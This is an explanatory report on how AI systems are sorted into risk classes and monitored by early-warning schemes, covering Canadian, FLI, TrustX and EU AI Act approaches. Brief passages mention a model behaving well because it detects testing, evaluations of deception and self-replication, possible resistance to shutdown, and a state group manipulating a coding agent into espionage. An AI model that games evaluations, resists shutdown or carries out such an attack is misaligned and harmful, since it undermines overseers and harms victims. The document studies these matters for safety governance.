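# Risk classes for AI systems and their use in early warning by specialist task forces

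## What risk classes and early-warning systems are

A risk class, or tier, is a category of AI systems subject to rules or safeguards set in advance. An early-warning system monitors for signs that an AI system belongs in a higher class than its current one, and alerts people who can still act. Both ideas are older than AI. Regulators grade medical devices by the danger they carry, and weather services issue flood warnings. Governments, companies and researchers have been adapting these ideas to AI since about 2018. Some of this work is now law, some is company practice, and much is still only proposed.

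One reason to sort AI systems into risk classes is that most uses of AI do little harm, so applying heavy rules to all of them would cost a lot for little benefit. *Risk levels*, a guidance page from Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), puts spam filters, product suggestions, customer service chatbots and computer games in the large group that faces few rules or none. Stricter rules apply to riskier applications, so someone has to define what counts as riskier.

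### Hazard, harm and risk

The vocabulary comes from product safety. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the likelihood of that harm with its severity. The guide splits likelihood into three factors, each of which a safeguard can address: exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of an event that can cause harm, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm once that event has happened.

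The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, uses the same formula. Its definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, describe risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. But the Act has a wider idea of harm than the engineering guide, since its definition of a "serious incident" includes breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. For example, a family's loss of benefits through a software error fits the Act's idea of harm much better than the guide's.

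"Hazard" also means different things in different fields. *Name it to tame it*, an OECD post, proposes calling an event an AI incident if it leads to actual harm and an AI hazard if it could plausibly lead to an incident. This sense of "hazard" is closer to an engineer's near miss than to a standing source of danger. The post is more helpful on severity, which it bases on the number of casualties, how far the harm spreads, whether it can be reversed and whether it may recur, though some of these are hard to measure.

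A system's risk profile is the set of facts used to decide its class: its use, abilities, reach and safeguards. Class boundaries have to weigh the likelihood of a harm against its severity. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, illustrates this with made-up figures. An 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while chances of 95% and 5%, respectively, might both be unacceptable. The memo's main argument for tiers is that they commit a company in advance. If it has already written down its boundaries and responses, it has less room to reinterpret an awkward test result shortly before a launch.

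### Models, systems and two examples

An AI model is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter, to make something people can use. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes official European wording that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own". A general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks, may be part of thousands of systems built by separate developers.

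The difference between a model and a system matters because tests often describe the model, while the harm comes from the system. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise a system, describes a language model with good benchmark scores. Its operator connects it to a tool that moves money and adds an approval step that reviewers treat as a formality. The scores are still accurate, but they are now of little use for judging the system's risk.

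Two invented systems show what a risk profile has to capture. The first, a claims tool, ranks welfare claims for a public office so caseworkers know which to investigate for fraud. The second, a coding agent, is a general-purpose system that writes and runs code on a user's instructions.

The claims tool is dangerous because of how it is used. Its software may be ordinary, and the same ranking method could sort a library's overdue notices without harming anyone. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) argues that risk arises from using a system for a particular decision and is not intrinsic to the system. It proposes measuring how much weight the output carries relative to other evidence and how bad a wrong decision would be. Both could be high for the claims tool. If caseworkers suspend payments based on the ranking, an error can leave a household unable to pay its rent.

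The coding agent's stated purpose, helping programmers, is harmless and would not put it in a high class. Its abilities make it dangerous, because an agent that can find and repair a security flaw has most of what it needs to exploit one. Early drafts of the EU law concentrated on risky areas of use, but Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that a sufficiently capable model could pose risks even in a domain that looks safe. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its coding agent, Claude Code, into spying on roughly 30 targets, as Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) recount in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*. The agent carried out some 80–90% of the attack by itself.

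The contrast is one of emphasis, because permissions matter for the coding agent too. A version that only suggests text for a programmer to paste is less worrying than the same model with access to live servers. But a scheme based only on use will tend to miss the coding agent, and one based only on abilities will miss the claims tool.

### Inherent and residual risk

Inherent risk is the risk before anyone counts the safeguards. Residual risk is what remains after them. Srivastava's paper contains a formula that makes the difference easy to compute. For harm that begins with a technical failure, the expected loss per case is

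P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of that harm.

Suppose the claims tool ranks 100,000 claims a year and wrongly marks 2% of them as suspicious. Without any checks, half of those errors lead to a stopped payment, which costs the claimant €600 on average. The inherent risk is 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 × €600, or €600,000 a year. Suppose a caseworker then reviews every flagged claim before the office stops any money, and catches four in five of the errors that would have led to a stopped payment. The share of errors that stop a payment falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the residual risk is €120,000 a year.

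If a scheme sets a class boundary at €250,000, the tool belongs in the upper class by inherent risk and in the lower class by residual risk. If the lower class does not require human review, an office whose tool was placed there because it reviews claims could then lawfully stop reviewing them. The expected loss would return to €600,000, but the tool would keep its lower-class label. This is the best reason for a scheme to state whether it classifies inherent or residual risk. Labels also cannot be compared otherwise, because "medium" before safeguards and "medium" after them may describe very different systems.

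Published schemes disagree on whether safeguards should lower a system's risk class. Srivastava's proposal sets the class by inherent consequence and does not lower it when controls exist. Caputo and colleagues would let some safeguards move a system into a lower tier, which rewards developers who build good ones. But if attackers can remove or bypass the safeguards, as the memo says is currently possible, an extremely capable system may belong in an unacceptable tier even with them in place. Shevlane and colleagues similarly treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misbehaves.

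The EU AI Act mostly classifies a system first and addresses its residual risk afterwards. Lawmakers set the classes by an abstract assessment of risk, according to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), though the criteria leave some of the concrete judgement to the companies involved. Article 9(5) then requires the provider of a high-risk system to ensure that the residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall (*Acceptable Misalignment*, 2026). Good safeguards therefore help a system meet the requirements of its class, but they don't usually remove it from that class.

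The phrase "before safeguards" is itself ambiguous, because developers train many models to refuse dangerous requests and sources differ on whether those refusals are safeguards. Caputo and colleagues count them as such, while Srivastava reserves the term "deployment control" for mechanisms outside the model's own judgement, which would seem to make refusal training part of what is being assessed. The same coding agent could therefore have two inherent risks, depending on the definition an assessor used. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a third baseline, defining marginal risk as the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. A model that is very dangerous in itself can add little risk if similar models are already on the market.

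The €120,000 is also a limited guide because it is an average, which hides the difference between two hundred households that each wait a fortnight for their money and one that loses its home. Srivastava limits the formula to harms with a measurable severity and refuses to put a price on the rest. The formula also covers only harm that starts with a failure. The spies who misused Claude Code needed the agent to work well, so an estimate of its error rate would not have measured the risk they posed.

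### The four steps of a warning

A risk class describes an AI system at one moment, but the facts it is based on change as developers add tools, users discover new tricks, and attackers improve. Caputo and colleagues therefore want developers to repeat the classification from before training until after release. An early-warning system ensures that this reclassification happens in time.

The standard account of early-warning systems comes from disaster planning. UNDRR's *Early warning system* (2017), the United Nations definition, lists four elements: knowledge of the risks, detection and forecasting, communication of the warning by an official source, and preparedness to respond. For AI, the process starts when someone detects a sign of risk, such as a coding agent breaking into a practice network that its predecessor could not enter. Someone then judges which risk class the sign points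 to, and someone warns a person with the power to act. That person responds, for example by holding back the release or restricting who may use the agent.

UNDRR adds that failure in one element can make the whole system fail. If each of the four steps (detection, judgement, warning and response) works nine times in ten, and failures are independent, the whole chain works about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If the first three steps always work but the response works only one time in five, the chain also works only one time in five.

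Each step can fail in its own way. Detection can fail because testers do not know how to bring out what a model can do. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that had existed for many months before researchers showed that asking it to reason step by step made it considerably better. They also raise the possibility that a model might behave well because it can tell that it is being tested. At the second step, assessors may have the right result but trust it too much, treating a pass on the available tests as proof of safety. The warning can stall for commercial reasons, since a report of dangerous abilities also reveals to competitors how good the next product is.

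Response is the least developed step. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention, through tests and conditions for release, and neglect the capacity to coordinate once prevention has failed. Mengesha attributes this to economics, since everyone shares the benefit of a well-prepared response but only the few who prepare it bear the cost. If that explanation is right, better tests alone will not close the gap.

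### Lead time

A warning also has to arrive early enough. The *Warning Value Chain Glossary*, a reference work for weather and flood warning, defines lead time as the period between the issue of a warning and the expected onset of the hazardous event. Slow detection or judgement delays the warning and so shortens the lead time.

Suppose a developer finds a worrying sign in the coding agent 45 days before its planned release, and the necessary safeguard takes 30 days to build. If experts need 10 days to agree on what the sign means, the lead time is 35 days and the safeguard is ready five days before release. If they need 20 days, the lead time is only 25 days, so even an accurate warning comes too late unless someone postpones the release.

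A warning scheme needs two thresholds. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become due. An early-warning threshold is set lower, so that people know a model is nearing the capability threshold before it gets there. A wider gap between the two gives more lead time but also causes more alarms for models that never reach the capability threshold. Developers can also gain time by testing earlier and smaller models for warning signs before a large training run begins, as Shevlane and colleagues recommend, although they concede that some abilities emerge only at greater scale.

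Warnings about AI differ from weather warnings in two ways. First, people can observe when a storm begins, but a company may be using a coding agent internally well before any public release. In that case, counting to the release date would overstate the lead time. Second, people can respond to a warning about a model by stopping its release, whereas they can't stop the rain after a flood warning. If nothing bad happens afterwards, it may be impossible to say whether the alarm was false or the response worked.

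### Where the ideas came from

Risk classes for AI came from lawmakers and developed separately from early-warning systems. In 2018 the German government appointed a Data Ethics Commission, and the European Commission convened its own expert group. The German commission recommended a five-level scale for algorithmic systems in 2019, and the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2023), in *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix*, call the Act the first comprehensive AI law proposed by any major economy. They describe its approach as a "Ladder", which ranks systems by the risks they pose, whereas a "Switch" only determines whether something counts as AI.

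The idea of early warning for AI risks came from the people building the models. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* appeared in May 2023, with 21 authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and several universities and research groups. The phrase "early warning system" comes from the announcement on DeepMind's site, *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023); the paper itself uses the more modest "early warning signs". It defines extreme risks as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars, or comparable disruption to the political order.

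The paper proposed two kinds of evaluation, or structured test of a model. The first measures what a model can do, across nine dangerous abilities that include cyberattack, deception, weapons acquisition and spreading copies of itself. The second tests whether the model is inclined to use such abilities harmfully. The developer's staff, outside researchers and independent auditors would run tests before, during and after training, and the results would inform decisions about whether to continue training, whether to release the model and how tightly to guard it. A team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had already tested GPT-4 and Claude for the ability to spread by themselves before their wider release. The paper predicted that the second kind of test would be harder to build. A model's statement that it doesn't object to being switched off is little evidence of what it would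 do if it had a real chance to prevent it.

Later in 2023, Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce began building a technical team inside government that could examine such models itself.

Only parts of this chain exist so far, and no single institution runs all four steps. The AI Act's classes and its residual-risk test are law. Testing against thresholds is mainly company practice. Many leading developers published frameworks for it after making commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, but Caputo and colleagues found the results diffuse and sometimes contradictory. A shared response is still a proposal. Mengesha suggests that companies and public bodies tell each other in writing, before any emergency, what they would do if they saw a given warning sign and how they would decide.

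## How a system is scored and placed in a class

A risk profile is a list of facts and a class is a single label, so every scheme needs a rule for turning a profile into a class. Under the published schemes described below, an assessor could use the same facts to place the claims tool anywhere from the bottom class to the top one, depending on the rule.

### The switch, the ladder and the matrix

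Mökander and colleagues reviewed earlier attempts to classify AI systems and found three underlying models, which they named the Switch, the Ladder and the Matrix. They judged each model by whether it picks out the right systems, whether people without expert knowledge can apply it, and whether it will still work as the technology changes.

The Switch is a yes-or-no test in which a system falls under the rules if it meets all of a few essential requirements. For example, a 2020 definition from the engineering association IEEE covers computer-controlled systems that work with some autonomy, draw their own inferences and adapt to their context. Almost anyone can apply such a test, but it sorts systems that differ by degree into just two groups. The claims tool probably passes the IEEE's test if it learned its ranking from past fraud cases and probably fails if officials wrote the ranking rules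 by hand, although a family whose payment stops is in the same position either way. Mökander and colleagues therefore think a Switch works only as a first filter, with closer scrutiny afterwards for the systems that need it.

The Ladder attaches heavier duties to each higher level of potential harm. The clearest example is the German Data Ethics Commission's five-level scale.

| Level | Potential for harm | What the commission proposed |
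|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | No special measures |
| 2 | Some | Transparency duties or monitoring, for example |
| 3 | Regular or significant | Also measures such as approval before use |
| 4 | Serious | Also measures such as a live interface for constant official oversight |
| 5 | Untenable | Partial or complete ban |

A ladder does not depend on any particular technology, so it stays usable as technology changes, but its levels are hard to tell apart. Even with caseworker review, the claims tool wrongly stops about two hundred payments a year. Someone has to judge whether that harm is "significant" or "serious", and the answer decides whether the office needs approval once or has to give a regulator a permanent live view. The people making the judgement may also have a stake in it. Mökander and colleagues point out that managers may prefer to handle a risk locally, because escalating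 it could end the project or bring in more oversight.

The Matrix describes a system along several dimensions. The OECD's version has four: the context of use, the data, the model, and the task with its output. This captures distinctions that a single scale misses. For example, a hospital is a critical setting, but the software that records its staff's working hours need not be critical. The approach takes a lot of work at the start of a project, and its categories go out of date as the technology changes.

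The three models are nested, since a switch is a ladder with two rungs and a ladder is a matrix with one dimension. Lawmakers and companies also combine them. The proposed EU AI Act, for instance, applied a switch first and then a ladder to the systems that passed. A full matrix only describes a system, so someone must still reduce that description to a single class. The main ways to do this are to add up points, count features, look up a cell in a grid, or estimate the probability of a stated harm.

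### Adding up points

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that supports a binding directive on automated decisions in the federal government. In the current version, of May 2026, 65 questions about risk carry up to 169 points, and 41 questions about consultation and safeguards carry up to 77. The score as a percentage of 169 determines the level:

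| Level | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

Suppose an outside company built the claims tool, it learned from past fraud investigations, and nobody can easily explain why it ranked one claim above another. The topics in the next table follow the wording in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). The maximum points are real, but the claims tool's points are assumptions to illustrate the arithmetic.

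| Area | Maximum | Claims tool | Main reasons for the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 | Serves disadvantaged groups; claimants have complained about earlier fraud checks |
| System | 17 | 7 | An outside company built and configured it |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 | Trade secret; hard to explain |
| Decision | 8 | 1 | Falls into one listed category, social assistance |
| Impact | 52 | 30 | A stopped payment can do lasting harm and is hard to reverse |
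| Data | 55 | 30 | Personal data from several sources; links to other systems |
| Total | 169 | 89 | |

The raw score of 89 is 52.7% of the maximum, which puts the tool in Level III. The office may deduct 15% from the raw score if its safeguards earn at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, which means at least 62 points. The deduction would lower the score to 89 × 0.85 = 75.65, or 44.8% of the maximum, and move the tool to Level II. Without it, the tool stays in Level III.

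One extra safeguard point can therefore change the class, even though the next fifteen have no effect. The size of the deduction also has little to do with how well the safeguards work. Caseworker review cut the expected loss from the claims tool by 80% in the earlier example, but the deduction for any set of safeguards is at most 15% of the raw score. It can change the class only of systems slightly above a boundary. For example, it can lower a system with a raw score of up to about 59% from Level III to Level II.

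The Canadian level thus mixes inherent and residual risk. Safeguards that an office reports in the questionnaire can lower the level, but the further measures that the directive then requires at that level do not lower it unless the office completes a new assessment with updated information.

Another weakness of addition is that low scores in one area can hide a very high score in another. A system that earned all 52 points for impact and none elsewhere would score 31%, which is Level II, "moderate impact". Such a system is unlikely to exist, but the example indicates how much the result depends on matters other than what happens to people, since data alone can contribute more points than impact.

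The same imbalance appears in a published assessment of a real claims system, which used an older version of the questionnaire. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a machine-learning model for employment insurance. The department has to recalculate about 300,000 claims a year when new information comes in. The model predicts whether each recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that officers can concentrate on the claims where the benefit would change. It scored 30 points, of which 18 came from questions about data and only 9 from questions about impact. That put it in Level I, where the directive requires no peer review and allows decisions without direct human involvement.

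The low score is based on the department's own judgement of its system. According to the assessment, the model is 90% accurate at identifying claims with no change, and the worst error is to close the file of someone who was owed more money. The department rated the economic impact as "little to no impact". Safeguards include random manual checks and a recalculation for anyone who asks about their file. But officials used the same paragraph about reducing the backlog to justify their answers on how long the effects last, on rights and on dignity. They also said both that the system connects to other IT systems and that its information stays in a closed system with no such connections. The contradiction did not affect the level, because the 29 mitigation points earned no deduction.

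Outsiders can find such problems because departments have to publish their results, and this openness is one of the scheme's main strengths. Departments also have to complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before the system goes into use. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer. This instruction is harder to defend, because an office that knows little about its system may get a lower class than one that has investigated it.

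The weights are not settled either. The World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that the team in charge of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* calls it a work in progress. One earlier version had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, so raw scores from different versions are not comparable. For example, Public Services and Procurement Canada published an assessment with a raw score of 54, reduced to 46 by the deduction. What both scores mean depends on the maximum that applied at the time.

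### Counting features

A simpler rule is to choose a few features that make AI dangerous and count how many a system has. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, proposed this for use in law. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) counts three features:

- Strong autonomy means performing many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight.
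- Strong generality means a wide scope, including tasks for which nobody specifically trained the system, and a significant ability to learn new ones.
- Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best or, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks.

A system with none of these features is in Tier 0 and faces no requirements. A system with one is in Tier 1, and national authorities audit it before deployment. A system with two is in Tier 2, and its developer must register the training run and later submit an assessment showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level. A system with all three is in Tier 3. Its developer needs approval for a safety plan before training, and a formal mathematical proof that the finished system is controllable before anyone may use it. Systems that exceed a limit on computing power are in a separate Tier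 4 and are prohibited.

The coding agent belongs in Tier 3. It is strongly autonomous because it works through long tasks without supervision, and it runs on a general-purpose model. The proposal already counted o3, an OpenAI model announced in late 2024, as both general and expert-level, so an agent built on a more recent leading model would also meet the intelligence criterion. If the developer removed the agent's ability to act and let it only suggest code, it would lose the autonomy point and drop to Tier 2. The change matters because Tier 3 requires a kind of proof that the Future of Life Institute said in February 2025 might soon be possible. Until someone can supply such proof, Tier 3 amounts to a ban on deployment.

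The claims tool does one narrow job and leaves the decision to a caseworker, so it has neither strong generality nor strong autonomy. If it ranks claims less accurately than an expert fraud investigator, it has none of the three features and nobody has to check it. If it is as good as an expert, it moves up to Tier 1 and needs an audit. This is backwards for harm caused by errors, because the less accurate tool is more likely to stop a family's payments by mistake.

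That is a fair criticism of the count as a general scheme, but the Institute designed it specifically around the loss of human control. It argues that systems are hardest to predict and contain when they have all three features. The count is easy to explain, and a developer cannot offset a worrying answer with sixty harmless ones. However, it assumes that the three features matter equally and treats each as either present or absent. An agent just short of expert level therefore gets the same zero for intelligence as a much weaker one.

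### A rubric for AI agents

The TrustX framework, which Liu and colleagues published in July 2026, is for organisations that build their own AI agents. An assessor scores an agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions, and a rule stops low scores from cancelling out high ones. Five dimensions cover what the agent can do: its autonomy, the scope of its decisions, its authority to act, the number of systems it reaches and its control over other agents. Three cover how harm could grow: whether actions trigger further actions, how many people an error would affect, and whether anyone can undo it. Four cover information: how long the agent remembers things, how sensitive its data are, whether it could piece together something harmful from scattered facts, and how many routes data could leave by.

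A single score of 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier, whatever its other scores. So does full autonomy, the highest of five autonomy levels, at which the user can only watch. Liu and colleagues call this the "critical dimension" approach and argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. They applied the rubric to a typical profile for each of seven types of agent.

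| Type of agent | Average score | Highest score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 2.33 | 3 | High |
| Tool-using agent | 2.08 | 3 | High |
| Robot, vehicle or other physical agent | 1.92 | 3 | High |
| Decision support | 1.42 | 3 | High |
| Transaction agent | 1.25 | 2 | Medium |
| Coding assistant that only completes code | 1.17 | 2 | Medium |
| Knowledge assistant | 1.17 | 2 | Medium |

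The claims tool would fall under decision support because it advises a human and takes no action itself. But it works with regulated personal data, and that alone makes it high-risk. The coding agent is also high-risk if it can reach live servers.

The framework also uses the average score, supposedly to separate the low and medium tiers, but under the published rules the average never affects an agent's tier. Any agent with a 3 is high-risk, and any other agent with a 2 is medium-risk. The remaining agents have scored 1 on every dimension, so their average is always 1. The low tier is therefore very hard to reach, and none of the seven profiles reached it. One of those profiles was a code-completion tool, although a separate table in the paper lists low as the expected tier for that kind of tool. An organisation that used the rubric might find most of its agents in the high tier, with little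 indication of which to examine first.

The evidence for the rubric is thin. Liu and colleagues tried it on profiles they devised themselves and did not score any deployed system. They did not report testing whether two assessors would give the same agent the same scores, or whether agents in higher tiers cause more harm. They acknowledge that scoring is subjective, and their own examples support this. They describe transaction agents as systems that execute purchases and payments, and full authority to execute transactions scores 3 on the rubric. Yet they gave their transaction agent a 1 for authority to act, the score for an agent that can only read or advise. A 3 would have made it high-risk.

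### Severity against likelihood

Many organisations classify risks with a grid, usually called a risk matrix. An assessor chooses one band for how severe a harm would be and another for how likely it is, then reads the class from the cell where the two meet. This grid is much narrower than the Matrix of Mökander and colleagues because it has only two dimensions. Vehicle engineers use a related table that also accounts for whether the driver could still control the car.

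The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox analyzed these grids mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) and found that a grid can rank one risk above another that has a larger expected loss (likelihood times severity).

Take a simple grid for losses of up to €1 million a year. It divides likelihood at 50% and severity at €500,000. A risk in the lower half on both scales is "low", one in the upper half on both is "high", and everything else is "medium". Now compare two risks:

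- Risk A is a 40% chance of losing €350,000. Both figures are in the lower half, so the grid rates it low. The expected loss is €140,000.
- Risk B is a 65% chance of losing €100,000. The likelihood is in the upper half, so the grid rates it medium. The expected loss is €65,000.

An office that dealt with the medium risk first would be dealing with one less than half the size of the other.

The grid makes the same error with other risks. If losses are expressed as fractions of €1 million, the likelihood and the severity add up to 0.75 for both risks (0.40 + 0.35 and 0.65 + 0.10). Cox considered a whole set of risks with that sum and found that every risk rated medium is smaller than every risk rated low. This happens because two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, here at 0.375 each, which is in the low cell. For such a set of risks, a random ranking would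 be better than the grid's.

The trouble arises when the more severe harms are also the less likely ones, which is to be expected with AI. A general-purpose model may give slightly wrong answers every day, while almost none of its users will ever try to build a weapon with it.

Cox also found that typical grids are so coarse that they can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. In the grid above, a 1% chance of losing €1,000 and a 49% chance of losing €490,000 are both rated low, although the expected losses are €10 and about €240,000.

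Cox then asked how a grid could meet the modest standard that every risk in the top class is larger than every risk in the bottom class. Under this standard, a top-class cell cannot share an edge with a bottom-class cell, because two risks on either side of the edge can be almost equal. A top-class cell also cannot be in the lowest likelihood band if that band starts at zero, because some risks in the cell would have an expected loss close to zero. This is a problem for anyone worried about rare catastrophes, which belong in that band. Cox advised people to use risk matrices with caution and to explain the judgements built into them.

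Narrower bands on a different scale avoid some of these errors. Suppose each band covers a factor of ten (a likelihood of 0.1–1%, then 1–10%, and so on), and the class depends on the sum of the two band numbers. A risk rated one step higher than another can still be smaller, but by less than a factor of ten. A risk rated two steps higher is always larger.

### Estimating the probability of a stated harm

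*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends similarly wide bands for advanced AI. Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, which first became prominent in the Apollo space programme, to estimate the chance of each sequence of events that could damage a reactor's core. In the AI version, assessors start from an aspect of the system, such as an ability or a kind of knowledge, and trace the steps by which it could lead to harm in society. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands and record their evidence and assumptions. A report card then brings the estimates together.

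To illustrate the method with a rough calculation and invented numbers, suppose that criminals make 20 serious attempts a year to use the coding agent for an attack, that 10% of them get past its refusals, and that 5% of those lead to a damaging break-in. That gives 20 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.1 break-ins a year. If each costs €10 million, the expected loss is €1 million a year. Unlike Srivastava's formula, this calculation covers misuse.

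The result is much less certain than any of its parts. If each of the first three numbers could be three times too high or too low, the expected loss could be anywhere from about €37,000 to €27 million. Most class boundaries would fall within that range. The calculation is still useful because people have to state their assumptions to do it. Anyone who disagrees with the final figure can say which step they would change, which is difficult with a label such as "medium".

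Wisakanto and colleagues themselves discuss a deeper objection. Engineers can divide a power grid into transformers and breakers, look up how often each one fails and combine the rates, but nobody can do this with a neural network. An AI system may also find a route to harm that the assessors did not consider, and its behaviour may change with further training. Structured estimates with written assumptions address part of this problem, but assessors cannot assign a probability to a pathway they have not thought of.

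Caputo and colleagues choose the method according to the harm. They want developers to use quantitative estimates wherever the data allow. They consider cyberattacks the best candidate for such estimates because cybersecurity has well-tested methods and existing channels for reporting incidents. They also expect AI to help attackers break into weak systems before strong ones, so minor incidents would provide data before major ones occur.

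Other harms do not fit this approach. The Oxford experts thought that the severity of losing control of an AI system was hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much, and that damage to fundamental rights seemed inherently qualitative. For such harms, they propose that developers choose representative harmful scenarios, then reserve the top tier for a scenario that happens in full and use lower tiers for partial versions. For the claims tool, in the full scenario, an office might stop payments to many members of one ethnic group and their appeals fail. In a partial version, the tool might flag the group too often, but caseworkers notice and correct it. Where even scenario-based tiers are impossible, the experts would base tiers on what the system can do.

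This answers some of Cox's criticisms better than others. The Oxford memo still includes a risk matrix, but calls for a number behind every category. The numbers make the categories less vague, though bands can still put two risks in the wrong order. To check the order, an assessor can multiply the numbers and compare the expected losses directly, using the grid only to display the result. Scenario tiers can't be checked this way. Their order depends on people agreeing about which outcomes are worse, and Caputo and colleagues accept that nobody can map every scenario for a general-purpose system.

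### Safety margins at class boundaries

Whatever the method, some systems will land close to a boundary, and measurement errors will put some of them in the wrong class. Caputo and colleagues propose a safety buffer that places a system in the higher tier if its measured risk comes close enough to the boundary. The buffer should be wider where measurements are less accurate and in the higher tiers, where developers would face a heavier burden of proof to shrink it.

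For example, the claims tool's residual risk of €120,000 a year, well below the €250,000 boundary, assumed that caseworkers catch four in five of the errors that would stop a payment. If caseworkers under pressure catch only half of those errors, the residual risk is €300,000 and the tool belongs in the upper class. A scheme that allowed for an error of this size, a factor of 2.5, would put every system with an estimate above €100,000 in the upper class, including the claims tool.

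With a buffer, an office that does not know its caseworkers' catch rate has to accept the higher class until it finds out, whereas on the Canadian questionnaire an unknown answer adds the fewest points. The office therefore has a reason to run a trial, because a more precise estimate would narrow the margin.

Buffers can also subject many harmless systems to heavy rules because nobody has measured them well. If an estimate is reliable only to within a factor of ten, which would be optimistic for the coding agent, the upper class has to begin at €25,000 instead of €250,000. Duties would still change abruptly at the boundary, so a system estimated at €99,000 would escape duties that apply to one at €101,000. But a buffer moves the boundary to where mistakes are more likely to result in unnecessary safeguards than in missing ones.

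## Classes set by use in the EU AI Act and similar laws

Under the EU AI Act, a company finds its system's class by comparing the system's intended purpose with lists in the law, and it does not have to score the system. The intended purpose is the use that the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Two identical programs can therefore be in different classes if their providers sell them for different uses.

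The Digital Omnibus, officially the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed the lists and has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, added a ban and adjusted some of the tests. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give advice on applying the tests. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

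### From prohibited practices to minimal risk

A provider checks the classes in roughly this order:

| Class | What it covers | What follows | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Nine practices, such as social scoring | No sale or use in the EU | 2 February 2025; newest ban 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk products (Article 6(1), Annex I) | AI in products such as surgical robots | Full set of high-risk duties | 2 August 2028 |
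| High-risk uses (Article 6(2), Annex III) | Listed uses in eight areas | Full set of high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 |
| Exempt uses (Article 6(3)) | Listed uses with a minor role in the decision | Written assessment and registration | 2 December 2027 |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) | Chatbots and AI-generated content, for example | Providers and users of the system must disclose the AI | 2 August 2026 |
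| Everything else | Most AI systems | Only a general duty to support staff's knowledge of AI | – |

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists the prohibited practices, including emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and some predictions of whether a person will commit a crime. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

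The Digital Omnibus added the ninth ban, on "nudification" apps and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Nudification apps make realistic intimate or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. An app intended for this is illegal. A general image generator is also illegal if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification. A person using a generator breaks the ban only if they use it to make such images.

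This rule is unusual for the AI Act because a system's class depends partly on its residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards. An image generator that would be illegal without filters may be legal with good ones. A harmless stated purpose does not protect the provider, although the stated purpose determines most other classifications under the Act.

An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent safety assessment. The Omnibus narrowed what counts as a safety component by excluding software used only for convenience, efficiency or other non-safety purposes, unless its failure would endanger people's health and safety. For example, lift software that shortens waiting times would usually fall outside the high-risk class, while software that stops the doors closing on a passenger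 would fall inside it. The Omnibus also moved machinery to a separate regime, under which the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law.

Other systems are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III. Its eight areas are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. The annex lists specific uses within each area. For example, it includes software that sorts job applicants' CVs but not software that books rooms for their interviews.

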